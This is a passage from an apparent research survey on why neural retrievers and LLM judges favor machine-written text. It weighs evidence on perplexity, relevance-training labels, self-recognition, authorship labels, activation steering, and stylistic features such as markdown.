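The proposed correction subtracts the estimated effect of perplexity from each score:

corrected score = score − β₂ × perplexity

With a β₂ of −0.44, if an original's log-perplexity is 0.44 higher than its rewrite's, the correction raises the original's score by 0.19 relative to the rewrite's, which cancels the rewrite's average advantage in the ANCE example. Wang and colleagues estimated β₂ from only 128 pairs. On DL19, the correction changed BERT's bias from −24% to +6% and TAS-B's from −49% to −10%, but it pushed ANCE's from −21% to +35%. Ranking quality usually fell by less than two points.

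This success is only weak evidence that perplexity causes the bias. The method measures the advantage of machine text in the 128 pairs and converts it into units of perplexity, so it could reduce the bias even if something other than perplexity produced that advantage.

### Retrievers before and after relevance training

All the retrievers in the first experiment had been trained on human relevance labels, most often from MS MARCO, a large collection of web queries with passages that annotators marked as relevant. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) therefore compares retrievers before and after this training. The earlier versions had learned without human relevance labels, for example from pairs of related web texts or automatically generated queries. The table shows the bias for the first search result in percent, where negative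 numbers mean a bias toward machine text.

| Retriever | Abstracts, before | Abstracts, after | Wikipedia, before | Wikipedia, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +20 | −26 | +18 | −23 |
| E5 | −117 | −38 | +51 | −17 |
| AugTriever Hybrid-TQGen+ | −11 | −76 | −96 | +7 |
| AugTriever Hybrid-All | +8 | −71 | −91 | −5 |

Before relevance training, the retrievers did not share a preference, and E5's preference reversed between the two collections. This counts against the idea that retrievers inherit the preference from a language model such as BERT.

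Xion and Nejdl conclude that training on MS MARCO consistently shifts retrievers toward machine text, but only five of their eight results moved in that direction. The other three started with an extreme preference for machine text and moved away from it. The training also made some retrievers much worse at retrieval. The first AugTriever model ranked a relevant abstract first for 46% of queries before training and for less than 10% afterward. Contriever's result is more reliable because the researchers used its publicly released MS MARCO version, which still worked well.

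Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, ran a larger comparison, with 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. They looked at who wrote the top five results, giving the result in position i a weight of 1/log₂(1 + i):

preference = human share of the weight − machine share of the weight

If machine text holds positions 1, 3 and 5, it has 64% of the weight and human text has 36%, so the preference is −0.28.

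All five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favored machine text on all 14 datasets, with averages of about −0.10 to −0.12. Five general-purpose embedding models, which learn from a wider mix of tasks, had no common preference, and neither did three unsupervised retrievers. One of the unsupervised retrievers, SimCSE, favored human text on 13 of the 14 datasets.

Huang and colleagues then trained the three unsupervised retrievers on MS MARCO. Training shifted the preference toward machine text in 34 of the 42 combinations of retriever and dataset. In the other eight, the retriever had already favored machine text, and training weakened that preference. Afterward, 38 of the 42 combinations favored machine text. In both studies, relevance training replaced a variety of preferences with a mostly moderate preference for machine text.

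Length doesn't fully explain this preference. The machine passages were usually shorter than the human ones, so Huang and colleagues had another model write longer versions. The five relevance-trained retrievers still favored machine text in 64 of 70 combinations, but the preference was weaker and only about half of these results were statistically significant.

### What relevance labels teach

Huang and colleagues attribute the preference for machine text to differences between relevant passages and others that are unrelated to the query's content. In MS MARCO, passages that annotators marked as relevant had perplexity 0.21 standard deviations lower than the rest of the collection, and their words were slightly rarer, by 0.05 standard deviations. Machine text differed from human text in the same directions, by 0.27 and 0.15. A retriever that learns to favor these traits will therefore also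 tend to favor machine text.

The mathematics of the training method shows how this can happen. The retriever learns to tell a relevant passage (a positive) from other passages (negatives). Its ideal score for a query q and document d is

score = ln( p(d | q, positive) / p(d | q, negative) ) + a term that depends only on q

Suppose 60% of the positives and 40% of the negatives are polished among passages with equally suitable content. A polished passage then gains ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points, and an unpolished one loses 0.41. The retriever has learned to reward polish even though polish doesn't make a passage more relevant.

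The researchers tested this by training BERT retrievers on MS MARCO with different negatives. When the negatives were passages that annotators had marked as relevant to other queries, positives and negatives had similar traits, and the average preference was only −0.023. Adding one negative per query found by a search system in the wider collection strengthened the preference to −0.097. With only negatives found this way, it was −0.109.

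Negatives from a search are also harder to tell from the right answer, which could have caused the difference. To test this, Huang and colleagues searched for hard negatives only among passages relevant to other queries. The preference stayed at −0.023, so the source of the negatives matters more than how they were selected. This is the strongest evidence for the account, though the negatives could still differ in unmeasured ways, such as how closely they match the query's topic.

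In *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026) isolate the same process with an artificial trait. They added the marker "[X]" to 90% of the relevant documents in a training set and to 10% of the others. Retrievers trained on this set had more trouble finding relevant documents without the marker, even though the marker carried no information in the test. Retrievers trained with the marker on half of the relevant documents and half of the others did not have this problem.

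Valentini and colleagues also found that three modern retrievers ranked some kinds of documents higher regardless of the query. The documents that annotators had judged relevant tended to be comprehensive, self-contained summaries of mainstream topics. That description would also fit many chatbot answers, but the study did not compare human and machine authors.

Training a retriever on labeled human text doesn't always teach it to prefer machine text. When Xion and Nejdl trained their four retrievers on human-written Wikipedia passages from Natural Questions, a set of Google queries, all four came to favor human text, with a bias of +33% to +96%. But Huang and colleagues tested a retriever also trained only on Natural Questions, and it favored machine text on all 14 datasets. Different negatives may be part of the reason. Xion and Nejdl describe no search for hard negatives, so their negatives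 may have been passages relevant to other queries. That would explain why their retrievers didn't favor machine text, but not why they favored human text so strongly.

Another experiment by Xion and Nejdl suggests that retrievers also favor the kind of text they trained on. The researchers repeated the training with the same queries but replaced the human passages with Llama 2's rewrites. All eight results moved toward machine text compared with training on the originals, and Contriever went from +96% to −50% on Wikipedia. If the negatives were also rewrites, the retrievers could not have learned this by contrasting machine-written positives with human-written negatives. Some form of familiarity may therefore contribute, even if perplexity doesn't measure it.

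### Averages, pairs and whose perplexity

Xion and Nejdl also tested perplexity. They argued that BERT's perplexity doesn't describe a trained retriever, because training changes the model, and that corpus averages hide differences within individual pairs. So they attached BERT's word-guessing layer to each trained retriever and computed the retriever's perplexity for both versions of each passage. They counted how often the retriever gave the higher score to the version with lower perplexity.

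The rate was near or below the 50% expected by chance for every model and dataset. On abstracts, Contriever's rate was 42.2% before MS MARCO training and 46.1% afterward. With about 300 pairs, chance alone would usually produce a rate within 6 points of 50%.

The measurements do not show even the weak effect of perplexity that could produce the overall bias. Among the queries for which the trained Contriever ranked one of the two relevant versions first, that version was the machine-written one 56% of the time. For predictability alone to explain this, the more predictable version would have to rank higher in roughly 56% of pairs or more, but it did so in only 46.1%. However, BERT's word-guessing layer may not work properly with a retriever that has changed during training. Errors in the perplexities would push the rate toward 50% and could hide a real effect.

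The three studies measured different things, which partly explains their different conclusions.

| Study | Model that computes perplexity | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | BERT | Averages at each temperature | Correlation stronger than −0.8 |
| Xion and Nejdl | The retriever itself, with BERT's word-guessing layer | Two versions of the same passage | Agreement near or below 50% |
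| Huang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 57.6 million query-document pairs | Correlation of −0.02 to −0.03 |

Averages can correlate strongly even when the effect on individual documents is tiny. If each increase in temperature lowers the average score by the same amount, the correlation is close to −1 no matter how small that amount is. Besides perplexity, temperature also changes the wording of a rewrite and possibly its polish.

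The correlations from Huang and colleagues mean that perplexity accounts for at most about 0.1% of the variation in scores. But most of the 57.6 million pairs presumably involve documents on unrelated topics, where relevance matters far more than style. Perplexity could have more influence when two passages have the same content. None of the three studies compared an external model's perplexity with the retriever's own on the same pairs.

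The results do not rule out perplexity as one of the traits that retrievers learn from labels. Relevant passages in MS MARCO are more predictable on average, so a retriever could learn to reward predictability as well as polish. The preference for predictable text would then come from the training labels rather than the underlying language model.

Huang and colleagues also tried a correction that doesn't use perplexity. They computed the average difference between the embeddings of machine rewrites and human originals, and removed that component from every passage's embedding. Across five retrievers and five datasets, 51% of the original bias remained, compared with 65% after the perplexity correction. The average difference can reflect any consistent trait of machine text, including predictability, so the better result suggests that the retrievers respond to more than perplexity.

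### From retrievers to prompted judges

Experiments with retrievers show that a model can favor another developer's text without recognizing its own writing, and that training labels can create this preference. Several retrievers can share the preference because they trained on the same labels or on labels with similar flaws. Preference data could affect judges similarly if the chosen responses share a style that raters did not mean to reward.

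However, a language model prompted to judge texts reads both together instead of comparing embeddings, and its training covers far more than relevance. An experiment with retrievers can therefore show that a cause is possible, but not that it operates in GPT-4 or Llama.

The size of the preference also differs. When a relevant abstract ranked first, it was the machine version 62% of the time with ANCE and 67% with monoT5, one of the re-rankers. Both figures are well below the 89% for GPT-4's product descriptions. Those descriptions were not close rewrites of the human listings, so they probably differed more in style. Judges may also be more sensitive to style than retrievers are.

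Prompted models also respond to author labels, as the experiment with story constraints showed. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, three language models had to answer questions from source documents and cite them. Telling the models who had written each document changed the quality of their citations by 3% to 18%, and could bias them toward documents labeled as human-written. This bias is the opposite of the preference retrievers learn from unlabeled text.

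## Testing whether judges recognize their own writing

Unlike a retriever, a prompted judge has writing of its own to recognize. The self-recognition explanation requires that a judge can identify its own text and that doing so changes its verdict. Panickssery and colleagues, who proposed the explanation, tested both requirements on news summaries.

### The news-summary experiments

"LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations" used 1,000 articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which come with human-written summaries. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarized the same articles. Each model then saw one of its own summaries next to one by a human or another model. In separate prompts, it answered which summary it had written and which was better.

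GPT-4 recognized its own summaries with an average accuracy of 73.5%, but the source of the other summary made a large difference. All three models found it easiest to tell their own summaries from human ones. Llama 2 could not distinguish its summaries from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 at all, and GPT-3.5 struggled to tell its own from GPT-4's. All three models also preferred their own text most strongly when the alternative was written by a human.

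Recognition and preference were therefore both highest where a shared preference for machine text would also appear. The human summaries in CNN/DailyMail are clipped notes, such as "Man says pickup truck was folded in half; he just has cut on face". A judge could easily spot such notes and also rate them low, without the recognition causing the low rating.

The researchers had no human ratings of the summaries, but one result suggests that quality doesn't fully explain the models' preference for their own text. When two of the models judged the same pairs of summaries, one written by each, their average confidence in their own text added up to more than 1. If they had agreed on quality, the sum would have been exactly 1, because both would have given each summary the same score and the two scores in a pair add up to 1.

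### Training a judge to claim text

To test whether recognizing their own writing causes models to prefer it, Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries, using 500 articles. Both models reached more than 90% accuracy, and their preference for their own summaries rose roughly linearly with their ability to recognize them. Training on one of the two article collections also raised both measures on the other.

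As controls, the researchers trained the same models to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, to always answer "1", or to answer at random. These models showed the same linear relationship between self-recognition and self-preference. The researchers also checked whether the recognition training had made the models write better summaries, but judges slightly preferred the summaries from before the training.

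The same line could also appear because the recognition and preference prompts were very similar, each with two summaries and an answer of "1" or "2". A model that has learned to pick certain summaries under one question may keep picking them under the other, even if its choice has nothing to do with authorship. The controls don't rule this out, because a model that has learned to pick longer summaries could also pick them under both questions.

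If recognizing a summary as its own makes a judge prefer it, recognition and preference should also correlate across individual pairs of summaries. After training on XSUM, this correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.74 in GPT-3.5 but fell from 0.73 to 0.58 in Llama 2. Panickssery and colleagues limit their claim to a judge's overall ability to recognize its own writing, and they describe their results as evidence of a causal link, not proof.

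St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, trained three open models to recognize their own text, then tested their preferences with a task less like the training. Each model ranked many models' answers to the same 805 instructions. After training on pairs of chat responses, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers an average of 0.76 places higher than before, and Qwen 3 30B ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower under five of seven training conditions.

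They also found that training a judge to identify another company's text as its own can make the judge favor that text. After GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model, learned to identify Qwen's answers as its own, it ranked them 1.14 places higher. Qwen, trained in the same way on text from a larger GPT-OSS model, ranked that model's answers 0.33 places higher.

St. Amand and colleagues take this as evidence that preference follows perceived authorship. But the training also taught GPT-OSS to choose text with Qwen's traits, and that tendency could have carried over to the ranking. A useful control would train a judge to pick out Qwen's text under the correct label, "written by Qwen". If the judge's ranking of Qwen's answers rose just as much, the claim of authorship would not explain the rise.

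### Who gets credit for good text

Without special training, models often misidentify who wrote a text. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) had ten models write "security questions" whose answers were meant to help a model identify itself. All ten models answered the questions without knowing their purpose. Each model then had to pick out its own answer from a set of two, three or five answers.

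When asked which answer they had written, the models tended to pick the one from the stronger model. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time. Models from different vendors favored one another's answers in a similar order. That order resembled public rankings of ability, with GPT-4 as the main exception, and stayed much the same when the researchers asked which answer was better.

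Some models did have recognizable habits. Llama 3 70B often began with a compliment, and Claude 3 Opus with a mild refusal. Among answers of up to 100 words, Opus identified its own answer 75% of the time when that answer contained a refusal, and 62% of the time when it had neither a refusal nor any other preamble.

In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They showed each model one text at a time and asked whether it had written the text. The models averaged 82% accuracy on texts of about 100 words and 72% on texts of about 500 words. Always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time, because each model had written a tenth of the texts. When the models had to choose the author from a list of all ten, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

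The judges named GPT and Claude models far too often. These models had written 40% of the texts but received 94% of the guesses for the short texts and 98% for the long ones. Only four or five of the ten judges ever named themselves, and GPT-4.1 always did. In the yes-or-no test, GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, identified nearly half of all the texts as its own. When asked who it was, it answered "Claude" half the time.

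Four of the models also gave their reasoning, and they often linked high-quality writing to GPT, Claude and sometimes Gemini. GPT-5 credited one text to Claude because of the phrase "not merely X but Y", but the text was written by Gemini, which used "not merely" more than any other model.

Bai and colleagues doubt that recognition is the main reason models prefer their own text, since a model can hardly favor text for being its own if it can't tell that it is. But choosing from a list of names is harder than recognizing a style, because the model must also know what it is called. In one case, GPT-5 dismissed "gpt-5" as a model that did not exist yet. Developers may also have trained their models not to claim authorship. GPT-5 sometimes answered "no", saying it shouldn't claim a text without being certain.

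St. Amand and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement between studies to the format of the test. They tested 21 models on summaries, chat, safety questions and code. Models recognized their own writing better when they compared two texts than when they saw only one, partly because a comparison makes differences in style easier to notice.

It also brings out differences in quality. The researchers measured each model's strength by its Elo rating, which is based on people's votes, and a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of comparisons. In the most common format, with both texts in the user's message, a judge's recognition accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 Elo points it had over the other writer. Against stronger writers, accuracy fell below chance. How often a model recognized its own text was closely related to how often it called that text better. One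 rate accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in the other, depending on the kind of task.

This suggests that judges may often claim a text because they consider it good, whereas the self-recognition explanation needs them to favor a text because they recognize it as their own. Davidson and colleagues suggest that because preference training repeatedly moves a model toward the best of several answers, "mine" may come to mean little more than "best". If different vendors' raters like similar answers, the vendors' models would also agree on which text to claim. This is a conjecture, and it would make recognition a result of learned taste.

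Quality does not explain everything, however. When St. Amand and colleagues estimated accuracy against equally rated writers in the same format, 21 of 23 model configurations scored above 50%, 17 of them clearly so. Some of this may come from length or correctness, which they did not control for, but it is hard to argue that current models cannot recognize their own text at all.

### What a label does to a verdict

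A judge that is told who wrote a text doesn't have to work it out. In the first part of the story-constraint experiment by Chae and colleagues, the judges rated every selection from 1 to 7 without labels.

Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. With selection quality and judge strictness controlled for, judges favored their own selections by an average of 0.18 points. Without the two judges that gave everything nearly the same score, the preference was 0.003 points.

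This result is only limited evidence against the self-recognition explanation. A statistical classifier could identify the model that made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, so the selections did contain a clue to their origin. But the judges saw no prose written by any model, and the clue may have been too faint for them to detect. If they couldn't recognize their own selections, the self-recognition explanation predicts no preference. The learned-style explanation also predicts none, because the selections didn't show any model's writing style.

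For the labeled test, the researchers paired selections that a judge had scored almost equally. They then labeled each one as either the judge's own or another language model's work. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points relative to the "other" label, while the real author made a difference of only 0.02. In a second experiment, with research proposals rated from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points but lowered the score for feasibility by 0.12.

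Labels had a less consistent effect on judges' preferences in Panickssery and colleagues' tests with news summaries. Swapping the labels reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on XSUM, but had no clear effect on their preferences on CNN/DailyMail or on those of Llama 2.

A label experiment can't show that a judge identifies an author without being told, or that it does so when asked about quality. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) used real authorship instead of labels. Models from four families saw correct fixes to drafts they had written earlier in the conversation, and a program checked that the fixes were improvements. As far as the experiment could detect, the models were no more reluctant to accept fixes to their own drafts than fixes to another model's.

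The "other" label is more relevant to shared preference. Eight of the ten judges in the Chae experiment scored a selection lower when told that another language model had made it than when told nothing. Just knowing that a text comes from another model is therefore unlikely to make a judge favor it.

Evidence from labels that contrast human and machine authors supports the same conclusion. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one small incident in many styles, and had GPT-4 write a version of each. Thirteen models then chose which version better fit the style.

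| Labels | Models choosing GPT-4's passage | People choosing GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 55.3% |
| Correct | 29.8% | 47.8% |
| Swapped | 64.1% | 61.5% |

The label shifted choices toward the passage labeled as human, by 34 points for the models and 14 for people. The models' choices shifted about as much when the label read "written by an award-winning AI". In a further test, 14 models judged one another's passages, and the average shift was 26 points.

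Literary writing may be a special case, since many people value a human author there for its own sake. Still, these results give no reason to expect that judges in the product experiment would have liked GPT-4's listings more if they had concluded that a machine wrote them. If perceived authorship helped the listings, it was more likely because judges mistook them for their own writing.

### Authorship signals inside the model

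When a model is asked who wrote a text, its answer may not reflect information present in its activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) found that a simple linear classifier could use these activations to separate a model's news summaries from human ones, even when the summaries were very short. The information is therefore available, but a judge may not use it.

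In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) tested whether a small model could recognize its own writing. At first, Llama 3 8B Instruct distinguished its text from both human text and other models' text in most of the datasets they tried. Much of this ability came from differences in length. When the researchers cut all texts to the same length, the model could still tell its own writing from human writing but could barely tell it from other chat models' writing. The base version failed at this task, so the ability probably comes from post-training.

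The model apparently did not rely on perplexity. In one collection, where it had continued existing documents, its own text was more predictable to it than the human text in 99% of pairs. It could have identified its own writing almost perfectly by choosing the more predictable text, yet its answers had practically no correlation with the difference in perplexity.

Ackerman and Panickssery then averaged the difference in activations between cases where the model correctly identified a text as its own and cases where it correctly rejected one. Adding the resulting vector to the activations made the model identify any text as its own, including human text, and subtracting it made the model deny writing any text. Removing the vector's component from the activations reduced claims of authorship from about 50% to under 30%. By adding the vector only while the model was reading one of two texts,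 the researchers could change which one it identified as its own.

The texts that activated this vector most strongly were cheerful and conversational. Those at the other end were unpleasant or highly technical. The apparent signal for "I wrote this" may therefore be partly a signal for assistant style.

Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, changed verdicts about quality in a similar way. Llama 3.1 8B compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and three models from other families provided a standard of quality. The researchers built one vector by averaging differences in activations and another by optimization, and they also tried DPO. The table shows the share of verdicts that each method changed when the judge was not told which model had written each summary.

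| Method | Chose its own summary, other models disagreed | Chose its own summary, other models agreed | Chose GPT-3.5's summary, other models agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimized vector | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| DPO | 49% | 11% | 8% |

A method that removed only bias would change only the verdicts in the first column. The averaged vector overturned nearly all choices of the judge's own summary, justified or not. It may have pushed the judge away from its own text in general, or from some trait of that text. Barzdukas and colleagues also derived the vectors from biased and unbiased verdicts, not from claims of authorship, so the vectors' success doesn't show that recognition caused the bias.

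Neither vector study tested whether a model's judgment of authorship affects its judgment of quality. Ackerman and Panickssery changed what a model said about authorship but did not ask it which text was better. Barzdukas and colleagues changed which text the model called better, without measuring whether it recognized its own writing. An experiment could test the link by adding the authorship vector to one of two texts and asking the model only about quality.

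### Text by "a model like me"

Strict self-recognition can't explain why a judge would prefer text from another vendor's model, but a weaker form could. The judge might respond to any text that a similar model could have written as if it were its own.

This version makes a prediction about the size of each preference. Let s, m and h be the rates at which a judge treats its own text, other models' text and human text as its own, and let b be the advantage this gives a text. Then, as a rough approximation,

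shared preference = b × (m − h)

own-model preference = b × (s − m)

If a judge claims its own text as its own 85% of the time, other vendors' text 80% of the time and human text 15% of the time, and text it claims gets a 60-point advantage, then the shared preference for machine-written text is 39 points (60 × (0.80 − 0.15)) and the own-model preference is 3 points (60 × (0.85 − 0.80)). This would fit the near-zero own-model term in the product experiment, provided that judges do claim other vendors' text almost as often as their own and human text much less often.

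In some tests, models could tell their own writing from human writing but not from other machine-written text. Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from human ones, and the same was mostly true of Llama 3 8B once the summaries were matched for length. The clearest case is in Asvin G. (2026), *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, which tested Llama 3.1 70B on one-sentence news summaries. The model assigned a probability of 85% to 88% to having written its own summaries. It was similarly confident that it had written a base model's summaries and assistant text it had not sampled. For human-written text, the probability was close to zero.

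G. then had the same model write summaries in the role of various characters. In its normal assistant role, the model identified the librarian's summaries as its own with a probability of 89% and the pirate's with a probability of 5%, although it had written both. Across 22 characters, this probability tended to be lower the further the character's internal representation was from the assistant's, with a correlation of −0.88. G. therefore describes the ability as recognizing the assistant's writing rather than the model's.

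Predictability seems to affect whether the model claims a text as its own. The model rejected famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence, even though it had memorized them and was very certain of each next word. But changing its internal signal for uncertainty moved its probability of claiming a text across nearly the whole range. Pushing the signal toward certainty raised the probability of claiming human summaries from 16% to 99%. Most of the effect came from changing the signal on the words before the summary. Changing it only within the summary never made the model claim human text.

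Other evidence counts against the weaker version. G. also reports that Llama 3.1 70B can distinguish its own text from other language models' text very accurately, so it is unclear how far its claims extend to other vendors. In the companion paper *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), each of five models was more certain of the next word when reading its own text than when reading any other model's. This difference was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. If judges use this signal, larger ones should show a clearer preference for their own text. Several models in the Bai experiment also hardly ever claimed to have written any text, though a model could be trained to deny authorship and still have an internal signal that it wrote the text.

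To support the weaker version, researchers would need to measure such a signal while a judge compares quality, with no mention of authorship. The signal would have to be stronger for other vendors' text than for human text, and changing it would have to change the verdict.

Even then, the signal might only reflect assistant style, and the weaker version would be hard to distinguish from the learned-style explanation. G.'s characters could help separate them. When Llama played a character, it usually claimed to have written that character's text. If perceived authorship drives preference, a judge playing a pirate should rate pirate prose higher, but a judge with a fixed preference for assistant style should still prefer it in that role. The instruction to play a pirate could also change the judge's preferences directly, so the experiment would also need a judge that is told to value pirate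 prose but not to play a pirate.

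## Changing the style while keeping the content

If judges respond to assistant style, rewriting both texts in the same style should weaken a judge's preference for one of them, and adding assistant style to one of two plain texts should create a preference. Both effects should appear no matter who wrote the texts, as long as the edits don't change the facts or arguments.

### Rewriting both answers in one style

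Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, tested the first prediction on own-model preference. Each judge compared its own answers to 500 everyday requests with another model's answers. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 judged the same pairs, and their combined "gold" verdict served as the measure of quality:

bias = how often the judge chooses its own answer − how often the gold judges choose it

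The gold judges chose Qwen2.5 72B's answers over Llama 3.1 70B's 54.5% of the time. Qwen chose its own answers 52.3% of the time, so this baseline gives no sign that it favored itself. Comparing Qwen only with Llama, which chose Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time, might suggest that it did. On 100 pairs that people also judged, the gold verdict matched the human verdict 74% of the time, compared with about 54% expected by chance.

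The gold judges are also language models, so any preference they share with the tested judges cancels out. The formula can therefore detect a judge's preference for its own model's text, but not a preference it shares with the gold judges.

The researchers then had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in an "attractive" or "humorous" style, and removed it from the gold panel for this test. The table shows the examples they highlight, with bias in percentage points.

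| Judge | New style | Bias before | Bias after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base model | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base model | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 | 58% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, assistant | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, assistant | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 | 40% |

The two large judges started with little bias, and changes of one or two points on 500 requests are weak evidence. The small judges changed more, but part of their bias may have come from guessing rather than preference. A judge that can't tell which answer is better will choose its own about half the time. If the gold judges choose that answer only 30% of the time, the formula gives a bias of 20 points. If the rewrite then improves that answer enough that the gold judges choose it 43% of the time, the bias falls to 7 points even though the judge is still guessing.

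*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* used the original answers from this experiment and found signs of such guessing. The smallest Qwen2.5 model chose its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time and other models' inferior answers about equally often. The assistant versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B still favored their own inferior answers by 5 and 7 points. Style could explain this remaining preference, but nobody has repeated the rewriting test with this control.

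Chen and colleagues also checked whether the rewrites kept the content. They plotted embeddings of one model's original and rewritten answers and found that the two groups largely overlapped. A plot like this would show a change of topic but could easily fail to show a lost caveat or an added example.

In a separate test, they trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same chat dataset, UltraChat-200k. Llama's bias fell from 10.5 points to 2.1, and Qwen's from 2.1 to 1.1. The starting figures are probably for the base models, although the paper labels them as the assistant versions. The paper gives biases of 6.1 and 7.6 points for the assistants the two companies trained themselves.

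The learned-style explanation predicts this result, because models trained on the same examples should acquire similar standards. But shared training also makes each model's text more predictable to the other and harder for the other to distinguish from its own, so the familiarity and self-recognition explanations predict the same result. The test included no human-written answers, so it can't show whether the shared training also strengthened the preference for machine text.

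### Hiding who wrote an answer

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, made much smaller edits. Their models answered multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles, giving a short reason for each answer. Each judge then compared its own answer with a rival's, with the pair shown in both orders. Mahbub and Feng focused on cases where the judge had answered wrongly and the rival correctly.

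Another model replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Thirty annotators compared the original and edited versions of 500 answers and saw no difference in quality. The table shows the results for four of the judges, counting only verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped.

| Judge | Chose its own wrong answer, before | After two synonyms | Recognized its own answers, before | After two synonyms |
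|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 73% | 66% | 8% | 7% |
| Kimi K2 | 71% | 68% | 67% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 72% | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 39% | 36% | 46% | 43% |

Changing two words altered some verdicts, but more than nine tenths of the wrong choices remained. Mahbub and Feng attribute the improvement to weaker self-recognition. Mistral's results don't fit this explanation well, because the model hardly ever recognized its own answers even before the change, yet its verdicts improved the most.

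Swapping words in the judges' own answers affected them more than the same kind of swap did when they compared two other models' answers. This suggests that the edit removed something specific to the judge's own text, which could be a clue to authorship or the text's predictability. Mahbub and Feng chose the edit partly because small changes tend to alter a text's perplexity more for the model that wrote it, a tendency that some detectors of machine text use.

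Mahbub and Feng then had each judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. The judges recognized their own answers more often and favored their own wrong answers more, though the paraphrasing should have removed most of the preference if style were the main cause. They conclude that once the styles match, a judge chooses the answer it agrees with. A judge might also have weakened the rival's reasoning while paraphrasing an answer it considered wrong.

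Agreement with the answer would also explain why models still made so many of the same wrong choices after words were replaced with synonyms. When *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* repeated the test with its control group, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B chose their own wrong answers 7.6 and 6.5 points less often than other models' wrong answers, while Llama 4 Scout chose its own 6.5 points more often.

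Mahbub and Feng swapped the explanations so that style and agreement favored different options. The judge now saw the rival's correct option with an explanation the judge had written, and its own wrong option with one the rival had written. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the correct option, while the weaker ones became less likely to. So the explanation itself influenced the stronger judges. Its style may have been the reason, but a judge may also find its own arguments more convincing.

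Code allows a stricter check on content, because a program can confirm that two versions produce the same output. Mahbub and Feng had another model rewrite solutions in a different programming style. They tested two Llama models as judges, each against six rival models. The judges' accuracy rose in 8 of the 12 combinations and stayed the same in the other four. Against GPT-3.5, Llama 3.3 70B chose the correct program 23% of the time before the rewrite and 55% afterward. Its accuracy at recognizing its own code barely changed, staying at about 14%. The samples are small, but the result suggests that coding style can affect a judge's verdict without affecting whether it recognizes its own work.

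### The same answer with and without markdown

Soumik's markdown experiment tests the second prediction, that adding a style creates a preference. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 answers in two versions, one with markdown and one in plain prose. Because the same model wrote both versions, a judge can't favor one just for having written it. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie. The style score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for plain prose, so 1 means the judge always chose markdown.

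| Judge | All topics | Math | Coding | Creative writing | Chose markdown on the 30 pairs people judged | Difference from people, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 97% | +40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 90% | +33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 83% | +27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 73% | +17 |
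| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.35 | −0.15 | −0.45 | 53% | −3 |

The human baseline is small, and Soumik was one of its two annotators. One annotator chose markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs, which is about chance level. A third annotator picked the first response every time, so Soumik excluded those answers. The average of 57% has a margin of error of about 13 points, which is small enough to distinguish people's preference from those of the Gemini models and Claude.

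Llama's gap of 17 points looks less certain, but it counts Llama's ties as pairs in which it did not choose markdown, and the two people declared no ties. Without the ties, Llama chose markdown in 22 of 23 pairs. Judges from Google, Anthropic and Meta therefore all favored the formatted version much more than these two people did.

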